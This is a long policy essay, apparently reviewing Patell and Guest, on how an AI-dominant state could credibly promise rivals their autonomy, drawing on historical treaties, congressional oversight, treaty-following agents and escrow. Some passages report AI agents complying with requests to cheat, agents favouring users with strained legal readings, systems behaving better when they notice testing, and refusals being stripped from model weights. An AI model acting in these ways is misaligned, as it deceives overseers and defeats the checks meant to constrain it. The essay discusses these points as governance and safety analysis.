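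*Reducible costs* are costs that a state pays at the start but can recover later, depending on what it does. A government preparing to fight might build bomb shelters, which are expensive but reduce its losses if war comes. Patell and Guest reverse this, so that the leading state recovers its money if it leaves its rivals alone, for instance by getting a deposit back. An aggressive state would also pay the deposit to avoid war. But if the deposit was worth at least 100, the aggressive state would lose at least as much by trampling its rival as it gained.

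Unlike reputation, reducible costs do not depend on voters or foreign governments caring about a broken promise. But they have to be large enough, and it is hard to think of any asset that a state about to dominate the world would value as much as dominance. Patell and Guest still rank them among the more promising signals. They also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling rivals' autonomy impossible or very difficult rather than only raising its cost.

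### Whether partial reassurance is enough

The game assumes the hardest case for the leading state, in which everyone knows that it will become dominant if its rival does not attack. Patell and Guest reply that real governments will be much less sure that dominance is possible, that the leading state will achieve it, or that this state would abuse it. A promise can leave a rival with some fear, as long as it reduces the overall risk below the level at which the rival would go to war.

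This makes the leading state's task much easier. The rival in the earlier example gives each of the three an even chance and so sees a one-in-eight risk. If war would be a tenth as bad for it as being trampled, it will attack only if it thinks the risk is above 10%. The leading state then only has to convince it that the chance of abuse is 40% instead of 50%, which lowers the risk to 10%.

The table shows how this changes as the rival becomes more confident that the leading state will dominate. The last column uses the 22% limit from the earlier example.

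| Rival's estimate that the leading state will dominate | Highest chance of abuse it can accept, if it tolerates a 10% risk | Highest chance of abuse it can accept, if it tolerates a 22% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 89% |
| 50% | 20% | 44% |
| 81% | 12% | 27% |
| 100% | 10% | 22% |

Patell and Guest's reply is persuasive for now, because moderate measures might be enough to reassure a worried government while dominance still looks distant and doubtful. The reply becomes weaker as AI improves, since part of the reassurance comes from the rival's doubt that dominance will happen, and evidence can remove that doubt.

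Powell describes something similar in the 1930s. At first, British leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they became increasingly confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede, which made war more likely. In the same way, a Chinese government that watched American AI systems begin to design their own successors might conclude that dominance was possible and close. It would then no longer accept an assurance that had been good enough a year earlier.

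A rival's fear of dominance might also fade without a promise if it learned that successive AI systems had failed to find submarines or stop missiles. Its ability to attack may also decline as the leading state grows stronger. In the earlier example, if the trailing state's chance of winning a war fell from 50% to 20%, war would be worth only 1 to it. Holding half of today's resources, it would then need only 11% trust to prefer peace. The most dangerous period is therefore probably in the middle, when the rival is fairly sure that dominance is coming but still thinks it can prevent it. Partial reassurance has to be strongest then, and the leading state may not know when that period begins.

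The reassurance may also alarm the rival. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for weapons designed by AI could suggest that such weapons are on the way. If an announcement lowers the rival's estimate of abuse from 50% to 40% but raises each of its other two estimates from 50% to 60%, the overall chance of being trampled, which is the product of the three, rises from 12.5% to 14.4%. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because such rules are only weak evidence that dominance is coming. That seems right for general statements about sovereignty, which reveal nothing new, but it is less clear for a detailed guarantee that describes what a system can do.

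Even if partial reassurance prevents war, it may not prevent sabotage. A rival that would go to war only over a 10% risk of losing its autonomy might order sabotage over a much smaller one. If a cyberattack would harm the rival 1% as much as losing its autonomy would, and had an even chance of stopping the leading state's programme, it would be worth trying at any risk above 2%. The rival would have even less reason to stop racing or stealing model weights, since both would protect it if the promise failed. A modestly credible promise is therefore enough if the leading state wants only to avoid war, but asking its rival to give up its own AI programme requires a much more credible one.

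## How earlier promises to weaker governments fared

No government has ever held a decisive strategic advantage, but many have promised to leave a weaker government alone and then grown stronger. If Fearon and Powell are right about commitment problems, these promises should have failed once the stronger government had little to lose by breaking them. Several did, though a few held even after the conditions that first made them safe had ended.

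### Two religious settlements

In the sixteenth century the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of several hundred mostly German territories under an elected emperor, split between Catholics and Lutherans. Emperor Charles V defeated the Lutheran princes in 1547 and tried to impose his religious terms on them. Five years later a group of princes with French backing turned on him and forced him to flee Innsbruck. Neither side could expect to win outright, and in 1555 they agreed to the Peace of Augsburg, which let each secular ruler choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his lands. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave.

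The Peace of Augsburg between Catholics and Lutherans held for about sixty years, but it left out Calvinists, and the two sides never agreed on what should happen to church property that changed hands after the signing. By 1629, a decade into the Thirty Years' War, Emperor Ferdinand II's armies had beaten the German Protestants and driven back the Danes, and he ordered Protestants to return all the church property they had taken since 1552. He claimed to be enforcing the peace, using his own reading of the disputed clause on church property. Sweden invaded the following year and soon received French money, and in 1635 Ferdinand suspended his order.

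The Peace of Westphalia in 1648 replaced the disputed rule by returning church property and public worship to what they had been on 1 January 1624. An agreement today could similarly settle who administers Taiwan by freezing control as it stands on the day of signing. The treaties also extended protection to Calvinists and made Protestants and Catholics negotiate religious disputes as separate bodies, so that neither could outvote the other. France and Sweden became guarantors. Rulers also lost some power over their own people, so when the ruler of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to win the Polish crown, Saxony stayed Lutheran. But the emperor kept most of his own Austrian and Bohemian lands out of the arrangement and suppressed Protestantism there.

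With those exceptions, the religious terms largely held until the empire dissolved in 1806. Better drafting helped, but the 1555 promise had survived Ferdinand's victories only because a foreign army intervened.

### American treaties with Native nations

The closest parallel to a runaway gap in power is the relationship between the United States and the Native nations of North America. The United States ratified about 370 treaties with them between 1778 and 1871, and many set a boundary and promised a nation the land on its side. In the 1791 Treaty of Holston, for example, the United States "solemnly" guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not ceded.

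That promise suited both sides when they made it. The United States had about four million people and a tiny army, and Britain and Spain could arm Native nations along its borders. Later in 1791, a Native confederacy in the Ohio country killed more than 600 American soldiers in one battle. Forty years later, the American population had passed twelve million, Britain had stopped backing Native resistance after the War of 1812, Spain had given up Florida, and prospectors had found gold on Cherokee land.

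Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. In 1835 American officials signed a removal treaty with a small Cherokee faction, and the Senate approved it by a single vote although the Cherokee government rejected it. The army drove about 16,000 Cherokee west in 1838, and by the usual estimate some 4,000 died. The treaty let the United States claim Cherokee consent to removal, and a dominant state might similarly install a government that agrees to end its own protection.

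The Lakota had stronger treaty terms. Their fighters had forced the army to abandon its forts on a road to the Montana goldfields, and in 1868 the Treaty of Fort Laramie reserved the Black Hills for their "absolute and undisturbed use". No later sale would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. An army expedition reported gold in the hills in 1874. After a war in 1876, Congress threatened to withhold the food that the Lakota now depended on. Nobody outside the United States would enforce the rule on consent, and Congress took the hills in 1877 with the signatures of about a tenth of the men.

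These treaties could fail even if most of the officials who signed them were sincere. Settlers and state governments often violated them first, and Washington then chose not to intervene. A promise that binds a government but not its companies could fail in the same way.

### Finland and Cuba

The Soviet Union, which had more than forty times Finland's population, made Finland two promises, breaking the first and largely keeping the second. The two countries signed a non-aggression pact in 1932, and Stalin invaded in November 1939. By 1944 Finland had lost two wars against the Soviet Union and given up about a tenth of its territory. In a treaty of April 1948, Finland promised to resist any attack on the Soviet Union through Finnish land by Germany or Germany's allies. Moscow acknowledged Finland's wish to stay out of great-power conflicts and promised not to interfere in its internal affairs.

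Finland kept its elections and market economy under its 1948 treaty with the Soviet Union, which lasted until the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1956 Moscow handed back a naval base near Helsinki decades before the lease expired. But it also interfered in Finnish politics. In 1958 it froze trade talks until a coalition it disliked fell. In 1961 it demanded military consultations under the treaty, and the main challenger to President Urho Kekkonen withdrew from the coming election. Finnish publishers and broadcasters learned to censor themselves.

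No outside power had guaranteed Finland's independence, so the difference from 1939 was in how much the Soviet Union would lose and gain by invading. In 1939 Stalin expected a quick victory, and his pact with Hitler had left Finland isolated, but the war killed well over 100,000 Soviet soldiers. After 1948, occupying Finland might also have pushed neutral Sweden into NATO, the Western alliance. Moscow had less to gain from an occupation by then, because Finland had already agreed to keep the Soviet Union's enemies out.

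During the missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy offered assurances that the United States would not invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles under United Nations inspection. Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, refused to admit inspectors, so the two superpowers never completed the bargain and Kennedy never put it into a treaty. Even so, no American president invaded in the following sixty years. The promise covered only invasion, and the Central Intelligence Agency went on supporting sabotage and plotting to kill Castro.

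Soviet backing for Cuba explains American restraint only until 1991. After that Cuba, 90 miles from Florida, was poor and had no powerful protector, yet the United States still did not invade. Cuba no longer threatened it, and an invasion would have caused casualties, created refugees and left the United States to govern the country.

### Hong Kong, Ukraine and Libya

In 1984 China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its own laws, courts and capitalist economy for fifty years after its return to China in 1997. Britain could not have defended the city, and the Sino-British Joint Declaration names no court or arbitrator to settle disputes. Hong Kong's best protection was its usefulness to China. In 1997 foreign companies relied on it as a way into the Chinese market, and its economy was about 18% the size of the mainland's. By 2020 it was below 3%.

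After mass protests in Hong Kong in 2019, Beijing bypassed the city's legislature and imposed a national security law. In 2021 it cut the legislature's directly elected seats from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90. Britain accuses China of a continuing breach of the 1984 Joint Declaration, which promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy. China says it has kept its word, though in 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document without practical significance. Britain responded mainly by letting several million people from Hong Kong apply to settle in the UK.

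Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and to refrain from force and economic coercion, and Ukraine gave up the warheads. American negotiators insisted on "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight. The three countries also promised to go to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

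Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. In 2014 President Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. An autonomy settlement that defined each party would rule out that excuse. Russia took Crimea almost without fighting, and the Western response was mild. It suffered far heavier losses after the 2022 invasion, because Ukraine fought and its supporters sent weapons, but the promise had already failed to prevent the war.

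When Muammar Gaddafi agreed to abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, the American and British governments offered better relations and Western countries lifted their sanctions, but nobody gave Libya a written guarantee. Libyans rebelled in February 2011. As Gaddafi's forces approached Benghazi, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft kept bombing for about seven months, until rebels captured and killed him. Russia and China, which had abstained in the vote, complained that a mandate to protect civilians had become a mandate for regime change.

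The 2011 intervention in Libya followed a real threat to civilians, and the Western leaders who had made the disarmament deal with Gaddafi had left office. He had been years from a nuclear weapon, so keeping the programme might not have saved him. North Korean officials nonetheless concluded within days that disarmament had been a trick. An autonomy settlement that allowed intervention to stop atrocities would have to deal with the same suspicion.

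### How often governments keep their treaties

Well-known cases are a biased sample, because people remember betrayals. Political scientists have counted more systematically how often governments keep their promises, mostly in military alliances. Two studies from 1980, by Sabrosky and by Siverson and King, measured only whether states joined their allies in wars. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many treaties cover only certain enemies or regions, and that many do not require anyone to fight. They compared what states did with what each treaty required, and found that states kept their promises much more often than the earlier studies had suggested.

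Berkemeier and Fuhrmann later extended that method past 1945 and found much lower rates. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compares the estimates and explains why they differ. The newest comes from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*

| Study | Wars covered | Promises counted | Share kept |
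|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Alliances of all kinds | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Alliances of all kinds | 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | What each treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | What each treaty required | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts only | 41% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Alliances that a war invoked | About two-thirds |

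Much of the disagreement comes from the years after 1945. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data include, by Storm's count, 59 tests of defence pacts before 1945 and 43 afterwards. Their percentages imply that allies honoured the pact in about 36 of the earlier tests (61%) but only 6 of the later ones (14%). Chiba and colleagues also find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but they trace that drop to a few closely related cases.

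Storm gives several reasons to distrust the low figures. The data include only wars between states with at least 500 battle deaths in a year, and these became rarer as alliances multiplied. Wars tested 53% of the defence pacts in force before 1945 but only 19% of those in force afterwards. An alliance that deters every attacker is therefore never counted. To count as having kept its promise, an ally must also join the war by sending at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100, so sending only weapons or warships is not enough. By this method, the United States has kept none of its alliance promises since 1945. But it faced only five tests, two of them in the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which it had promised to defend.

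For an autonomy settlement, the conditions under which governments break promises matter more than the average rate at which they do so. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, finds that changes in a state's power or in how it makes policy strongly predict a broken promise. These changes closely resemble the power shift and the type shift that Patell and Guest describe. Major powers break their treaties more often than smaller ones. Non-democracies also break theirs more often than democracies, which would seem to favour an American promise over a Chinese one. But Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies only look more reliable because they tend to be in peaceful regions, where nobody tests their commitments.

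Non-aggression pacts are closer to an autonomy settlement, since each side promises only not to attack the other. Mattes and Vonnahme studied 75 of them and found that they reduced military conflict between the signatories, though the effect weakened over time. In *Allying for Peace*, Long, Nordstrom and Baek argue that non-aggression clauses lengthen peace between allies, as do permanent organisations and procedures for settling disputes. Other researchers have found no effect, or even more conflict. In *Non-aggression pacts*, Lanoszka (2025) attributes much of this disagreement to the data. One widely used list has 137 agreements, but only 29 are labelled non-aggression pacts. Many of the others are friendship treaties, and at least fifteen are peace treaties or ceasefires.

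Of those 29 pacts, 22 date from 1925 to 1941. The Soviet Union signed twelve of them and Nazi Germany six, including the one they signed with each other. By the end of 1941, one signatory had invaded or annexed the other in nine of these seventeen pacts. The victims included Poland, Denmark, Finland and the three Baltic states. Lanoszka argues that both powers used the pacts to look respectable and to keep their opponents from uniting.

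This supports the signalling argument that a state planning aggression has strong reasons to sign. A statistical average for non-aggression pacts therefore includes both sincere neighbours and governments buying time, and a trailing state cannot use it to work out which kind it faces. Mattes and Vonnahme's finding that the pacts' effect fades over time is also discouraging, because an autonomy settlement would have to last indefinitely.

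### Dominant states that bound themselves

The most hopeful evidence comes from states that limited their own power after winning a major war. In 1945 the United States had by far the largest economy and was the only country with nuclear weapons. It then helped create the United Nations, the international monetary system agreed at Bretton Woods, and NATO, all of which gave weaker governments some say over its conduct.

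Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) explains this as self-interest. A state that wins a major war gains a "windfall" of power and can use it to dominate the others, abandon them, or build an order that they accept. To build such an order, the winner submits to institutions that limit how it uses its power, and in return the others accept rules that suit it. The winner gives up some immediate gains, but governing by consent takes less effort than coercion, and the order can last after the winner's power declines. Such institutions reduce what Ikenberry calls the "returns to power", so that losing a contest no longer means losing everything, which is also the aim of an autonomy settlement.

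Ikenberry also thinks that a wider gap in power makes the bargain easier, because a stronger leader can wait longer for its rewards and weaker states have more to fear from staying outside. Patell and Guest's power shift problem suggests the opposite, since a given penalty hurts a more dominant state less. But Ikenberry's winners expected their lead to be temporary and wanted to benefit from it for as long as possible. A state with a decisive strategic advantage expects to keep its lead indefinitely, so it has no later weakness to prepare for.

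Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's account of restraint but doubts that "binding institutions" such as NATO and the World Trade Organization explain it. Ikenberry himself says that the United States tried to tie others down while staying as free as possible. The National Interest's *Pushing Restraint* questions the role of democracy, since Britain was hardly a democracy when it helped build the settlement of 1815. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval, and its allies could not stop it. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After victory*, treated that war as one test of his argument.

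American conduct in Latin America is harder for the theory to explain. The charter of the Organization of American States, which the United States signed in 1948, forbids members to intervene in one another's affairs for any reason. Yet the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected president in 1954, and more than 20,000 American troops landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965. The United States was a democracy that joined institutions in both Western Europe and Latin America within a few years, but it treated the governments of the two regions very differently. It needed the Western European governments as allies against the Soviet Union, whereas the Latin American ones could do little to hurt it and had nowhere else to turn.

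Ikenberry replies to the Cold War explanation by pointing out that Western institutions survived the Soviet collapse. He also argues that these institutions made Soviet leaders more willing to accept a united Germany inside NATO, because they made the West seem less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. Russian leaders have since complained that NATO's expansion broke assurances given in 1990, and they no longer regard the episode as a reason to trust institutions. Western governments deny having agreed to any limit on expansion.

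### Which promises would survive dominance

The religious terms of 1648, the Finnish treaty and the pledge to Cuba lasted because breaking them would have hurt the stronger side badly or gained it little. The weaker party usually had outside help as well, though Finland had no guarantor and Cuba lost its guarantor in 1991. Dominance by one AI system would remove some of these protections more completely than others.

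| Promise | What restrained the stronger side | What a decisive strategic advantage would change |
|---|---|---|
| Peace of Westphalia | Foreign guarantors and a rough balance between the confessions | No guarantor would be strong enough to intervene |
| Treaties with Native nations | Rival empires and Native armies, until about 1815 | Nothing, since the promises failed at a smaller gap |
| Finland, 1948 | The cost of an occupation and its small benefit | The cost would mostly disappear |
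| Cuba, 1962 | Soviet protection, and later the small benefit of invading | The promise might hold if the benefit stayed small |
| Hong Kong, 1984 | The city's value to the mainland's economy | The leading state would need nothing the weaker side produced |
| Budapest Memorandum, 1994 | The prospect of sanctions | Nothing, since the promise failed at a smaller gap |

Of these restraints, only the small gain from breaking a promise could plausibly survive, and it offers less safety than the Cuban case suggests. Suppose that overthrowing a rival government would bring the leading state a gain of 2 and losses of 10, so it keeps its word. If AI reduces the losses to 1, because machines do the fighting and then run the occupied country, the same small gain makes betrayal worthwhile. The United States left Cuba alone after 1991, when an invasion was within its means but would still have meant sending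 soldiers to die.

China would also be a more tempting target than Cuba. A dominant United States might want control of China's chip factories and data centres because they are valuable, as settlers wanted the Black Hills for their gold, or because it feared they could one day support a rival AI system. A trailing state could reduce the temptation, for example by accepting inspections that show it is not building a dominant system, much as Finland agreed to keep Moscow's enemies off its land. But Finland also kept its army, and a trailing state that gave up its defences along with its AI programme would be closer to the position of the Lakota in 1877.

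Restraints inside the stronger state, such as courts, do not depend on the weaker state's power, and they have sometimes worked after the weaker side had no other protection left. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million for the taking of the Black Hills, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. In 2020 it ruled that the Creek reservation in Oklahoma still exists, because Congress had never clearly abolished it. Both rulings came more than a century after the treaties, when obeying them required little sacrifice from the country. In 1832, when Georgia wanted Cherokee land, the Court ruled for the Cherokee, but the United States later forced them off it anyway.

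## What the leading state can do by itself to make its promise credible

The Supreme Court ruled for the Sioux and the Creek when the United States had little to lose by obeying. A leading state that wants rivals to believe its promise needs restraints that still work when breaking the promise is tempting, and it has to set them up before it becomes dominant. Patell and Guest survey what the United States could do on its own, from holding regular talks with rivals to handing valuable assets to a foreign country. They expect no single measure to be enough, but they think several together might reassure a rival that still doubts whether dominance is coming.

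### Talks and appointments

The United States has already promised to respect other states' sovereignty in the UN Charter, and it made the same promise to China in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. Repeating the promise in private requires no sacrifice, so an aggressive government would repeat it too.

Patell and Guest still see uses for regular talks. A rival that hears officials stress the same goals year after year may revise its view of what they want. Talks can also draw attention to gains both sides expect, such as cures for diseases, which make American progress look less like a pure loss to the rival. And they help Washington find out whether its reassurances are working. Otherwise it might learn that they had failed only when an attack began. But the officials in these talks do not know how a future president would behave once no rival could resist him.

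A president could also appoint people whose careers show that they take sovereignty seriously, especially to the Pentagon posts that oversee secret weapons programmes. Foreign analysts can read an official's old speeches, which nobody can now change. But the president can dismiss the official, and someone who argued for restraint when the United States had strong rivals may think differently when it has none.

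### More say for Congress

The weapons a rival would fear most would probably sit inside special access programmes, which the Pentagon uses to protect its most sensitive projects. Congress normally receives reports on these programmes, but the defence secretary can "waive" one, leaving information out of the reports and briefing only a few leaders and senior staff of the defence and intelligence committees. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could stop granting waivers for weapons derived from AI and declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. Congress could go further and forbid the waivers.

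A rival would know only that the extra briefings had told more Americans about the weapons, including members of the opposing party who might object or leak. The Pentagon would resist the extra briefings because those members might do so.

Congress could also demand a larger role in any first strike, meaning an attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used limited force on their own authority. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires them to report such action to Congress within 48 hours and to stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. An AI attack that disarmed a rival in one afternoon would be over before the president had to report it. Bills introduced in 2014, 2021 and 2023 would have revised or replaced the resolution, but none became law.

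Even a duty to consult Congress would give members a chance to object, and a president who ignored them would face more political backlash. A duty to win a public vote would constrain the president much more, because a disarming strike depends on surprise and the target would hear the debate. Presidents would fight such a law for that reason. Courts would probably not order a president to obey it, since judges have usually declined to settle disputes over war powers.

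Covert action needs separate rules. The president must normally tell the two intelligence committees about an operation within 48 hours of approving it and before it begins. But there are three exceptions:

- In "extraordinary circumstances" the president can tell only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior members of the intelligence committees.
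- The president can say nothing beforehand and inform the committees later "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning Congress and the White House have disputed.
- After 180 days the president can go on withholding information from the full committees by notifying the Gang of Eight that the circumstances still hold.

Together, these could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. Patell and Guest suggest replacing "timely" with a fixed deadline, ending the 180-day extension, and telling the armed services and foreign affairs committees about operations that amount to using force.

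In an earlier example, a 3% chance each year that the American government turns aggressive amounted to a risk of about 26% over ten years. If Congress blocked half of such attempts, the ten-year risk of betrayal would fall to about 14%. A rival that could accept a 22% risk would then hold back, but one that could accept only 10% would still attack. Congress would probably block fewer than half, because a president who wants to overthrow the Chinese government is most likely to win office when many legislators want the same thing.

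The executive branch could also restrict itself, for instance by ruling out first strikes in a national security memorandum or in the military's standing rules of engagement, though a new president can replace a memorandum in a day. The defence bill for fiscal 2026 provided for a Pentagon steering committee on future AI, which could write respect for sovereignty into its guardrails.

### Writing the promise into AI systems

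If AI systems do most of the work of designing weapons, planning operations and running cyberattacks, a government that wants to overthrow a rival will need their help. Developers could therefore write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications and train their models to follow them, though this training sometimes fails.

Patell and Guest think such a clause would send a weak signal even if officials could easily get around it. The government could strengthen the signal with rules for its own use of AI that give as few people as possible access to models without the clause, require an audit whenever the clause is removed, and allow changes to the specification only through a public process. An official who wanted to misuse a model would then have to break several rules and involve more people. The government could also pay for research on making models follow their specifications,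 but developers want that anyway, so the spending would be weak evidence of its intentions.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version, in which AI agents loyally carry out their users' instructions but refuse any action that would violate a particular treaty. Agents here are AI systems that can pursue a goal over many steps without detailed supervision.

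Suppose an official tells such an agent to gain access to the network that controls China's power grid. The settlement permits spying but forbids disabling networks, and the same access could serve either purpose. In the simplest design, the agent would write out its reasoning before acting:

1. It would ask whether the goal, or any step it planned to take, raised a treaty problem.
2. It would find the clause on computer networks and work through the plausible readings.
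3. If the text was unclear, it would consult other international law or the rulings of a panel set up under the treaty, and rank the readings.
4. It would estimate the chance that the action was a breach and compare that with the level of legal risk that the treaty allowed.
5. It would then go ahead or refuse, and it might suggest a lawful alternative, such as collecting intelligence without installing anything that could switch the power off.

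The agent would not need to do this for every task. Just as most people obey the law without consulting a lawyer, an agent could save its full analysis for doubtful cases or reuse the reasoning of agents that had handled similar cases.

The risk limit in the fourth step would need to cover the total risk from everything a government's agents do, with a much lower limit for actions that could not be undone. If the treaty only limited the chance of breach to 1% for each action, agents that carried out 1,000 borderline actions a year could commit about ten breaches a year while obeying their instructions perfectly.

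Treaty-following agents might suit an autonomy settlement for two reasons. First, Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that if agents could not carry out forbidden orders, a rival would need less intrusive monitoring of what a government ordered them to do. Second, they argue that treaty-following design would restore some of the restraint lost when AI replaces people. A human officer may refuse an illegal order, as General Xu did in 1989, or may leak it, or may fear prosecution and foreign sanctions. An agent that is loyal to its government and indifferent to law would not be restrained in any of these ways. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which people asked human and machine agents to cheat on their behalf, and the machines complied much more often.

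It would also allow longer treaties. Agents can read very long documents quickly, so the parties could write separate rules for individual military bases or undersea cables and settle in advance how to treat the most likely loopholes. That would help prevent several of the evasions of the sample clause, though negotiators would have to agree on every extra page.

Present systems can do only part of this job. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written legal arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, the best-known student contest in international law. The judges gave them average to superior scores, with some near-perfect ones, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis ran a test closer to a rival's concerns, asking AI models how lawyers establish a rule of customary international law. The models described the method correctly, but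 further questioning showed that they had not used it to reach their own answers. They had run a general literature search that included unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit groups.

An agent's written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to why it acted. Agents are also biased towards the user, because the usual training rewards answers that people like. An agent working for Washington might accept a strained reading of the treaty, or assume unlikely facts, if that made its orders appear lawful. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the whole proposal is poorly suited to models whose output is probabilistic. An agent might refuse an order and later accept the same one.

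Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that today's agents are too brittle for the scheme, but they suggest a way around the problem of hidden reasoning. The parties could test the agents on many cases until both sides accepted the answers, without needing to know how the agents reached them. People assess human judges in roughly this way, by their consistency and independence. Such testing is less reliable for AI systems, because some of them notice that they are being tested and behave better.

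An AI system's good legal reasoning does not help if the facts it is given are false. An autonomy settlement needs a self-defence exception, so a president could feed his agents forged radar records of a Chinese attack, and even a system that followed the treaty perfectly would then help him strike. The rival would also want to know which agents the treaty covered. If it bound only the Pentagon's, the president could give the task to another department or to a company.

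Limits built into chips would not depend on a model's judgment. Patell and Guest discuss "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms that would operate on the hardware used to run AI systems and could keep those systems from having certain capabilities. If outsiders could verify these limits, a rival would not have to trust American software. The proposal's developers say the technology might still need several years of work. Chips already in American data centres would lack it, so the government would have to replace or retire them.

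### Four obstacles to a guarantee

The measures so far mostly make betrayal harder or more embarrassing. A foreclosure guarantee is meant to make it impossible. Developers could build AI systems without the abilities that threaten rivals, such as designing new kinds of weapons, or build systems that have these abilities but refuse to use them, even when the president asks. Patell and Guest see four obstacles, most of which affect both approaches.

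Nobody can yet steer AI systems well enough to make them reliably refuse particular requests, and users regularly get them to do things their developers tried to prevent. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Removing an ability is no easier, because dangerous skills tend to develop along with general ones. A system that knows enough physics and engineering to improve aircraft may also be good at designing missiles.

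Even a perfect guarantee won't reassure a rival that cannot check it. The rival would need to believe that the systems it knows about cannot or will not help to overthrow it, and that no unknown systems exist. To check the known systems, it would have to examine the version in use as well as the one it tested, because anyone who holds the model weights can easily strip out trained refusals. To rule out unknown systems, it would have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. Both kinds of checking may reveal how to build a stronger system, which is what Washington most wants to hide.

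An AI system that keeps the promise itself could still help the leading state break it through civilian research. For example, it might design cheap underwater sensors to track fish stocks and ocean temperatures. The navy could later use those sensors to find Chinese submarines, with ordinary software that has no specification. Developers could tell their systems to refuse all research with a possible military use, but that would rule out much of the medicine, energy and materials science that makes advanced AI worth having. A narrower rule would require someone to predict which inventions will matter militarily, which gets harder as research speeds up.

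*Successors.* If AI systems help to build the next generation, the guarantee has to survive every handover. Ordering each system to preserve it is dangerous, as earlier sections described, chiefly because developers could no longer correct a mistake. Small chances of failure also add up over generations. If each generation passes the guarantee on intact with a probability of 95%, it survives ten generations only about 60% of the time. At 99%, it survives ten generations about 90% of the time and twenty about 82%. An intelligence explosion could run through many generations before a rival had finished testing one.

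These obstacles rule out a complete guarantee for now, and perhaps for as long as it would matter. They interfere less with the more modest aim of making betrayal slower and more visible. A specification that stops ordinary officials from breaking the promise, and forces a president to find engineers willing to remove it, might still lower a rival's estimate of the danger.

### Escrow

The remaining proposals put something valuable at risk. Patell and Guest call them speculative. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today, and that it is far from obvious that it should. They offer these proposals for a situation in which war looks close and ordinary reassurance has failed.

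In an escrow arrangement, the leading state would give a third party something valuable, get it back if it left its rivals alone, and lose it otherwise. Such a deposit is one of the reducible costs described earlier.

The deposit needed depends on how likely a dominant state is to lose it. In the earlier game, dominating its rival was worth 100 points to an aggressive state. A deposit worth 100 points would be just enough to stop that state if it was certain to lose the deposit. If it had an even chance of taking the assets back by force, its expected loss would be only half the deposit's value, so the deposit would have to be worth 200 points.

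A larger deposit also frightens restrained states. Such a state expects to get its assets back, but the holder might confiscate them unfairly, or a rival might fake evidence of a violation. If refusing the deposit meant certain war, a restrained state should accept this risk as long as its expected loss from the deposit stayed below the 10 points it would lose in the war.

| Chance that a dominant state takes the deposit back | Smallest deposit that stops an aggressive state | Highest chance of unfair loss a restrained state can accept |
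|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 200 | 5% |
| 80% | 500 | 2% |
| 95% | 2,000 | 0.5% |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that war is certain without the deposit. If war were only 10% likely, each figure would be a tenth as large, and a restrained state would need to be 99% sure of fair treatment even in the first row.

A deposit in dollars would have to be absurdly large. If a president valued dominance at just one year of American output, the deposit would have to be about $30 trillion, more than four years of federal spending. Like the $1 trillion penalty in the earlier example, a fixed deposit would also matter less as the economy grew, so Patell and Guest suggest raising it over time. But the largest payments would then fall due just as the leading state became strong enough to stop making them. Dollars would also be poor collateral because the United States can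 create them.

They also suggest assets that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. The original Declaration of Independence, for example, would still be scarce after an intelligence explosion. But the risk of losing it would probably not deter a president who wanted to rule the world.

The return date is as hard to set as the amount. If the assets came back on a fixed date, an aggressive president would wait until the day after to break the promise. Returning them in instalments gives protection only while the remaining deposit is large enough to deter betrayal. Suppose a deposit worth 200 came back in ten yearly payments of 20. After the fifth payment, the remaining 100 would be just enough. After the sixth, only 80 would remain, and the leading state would gain more from betrayal than it lost.

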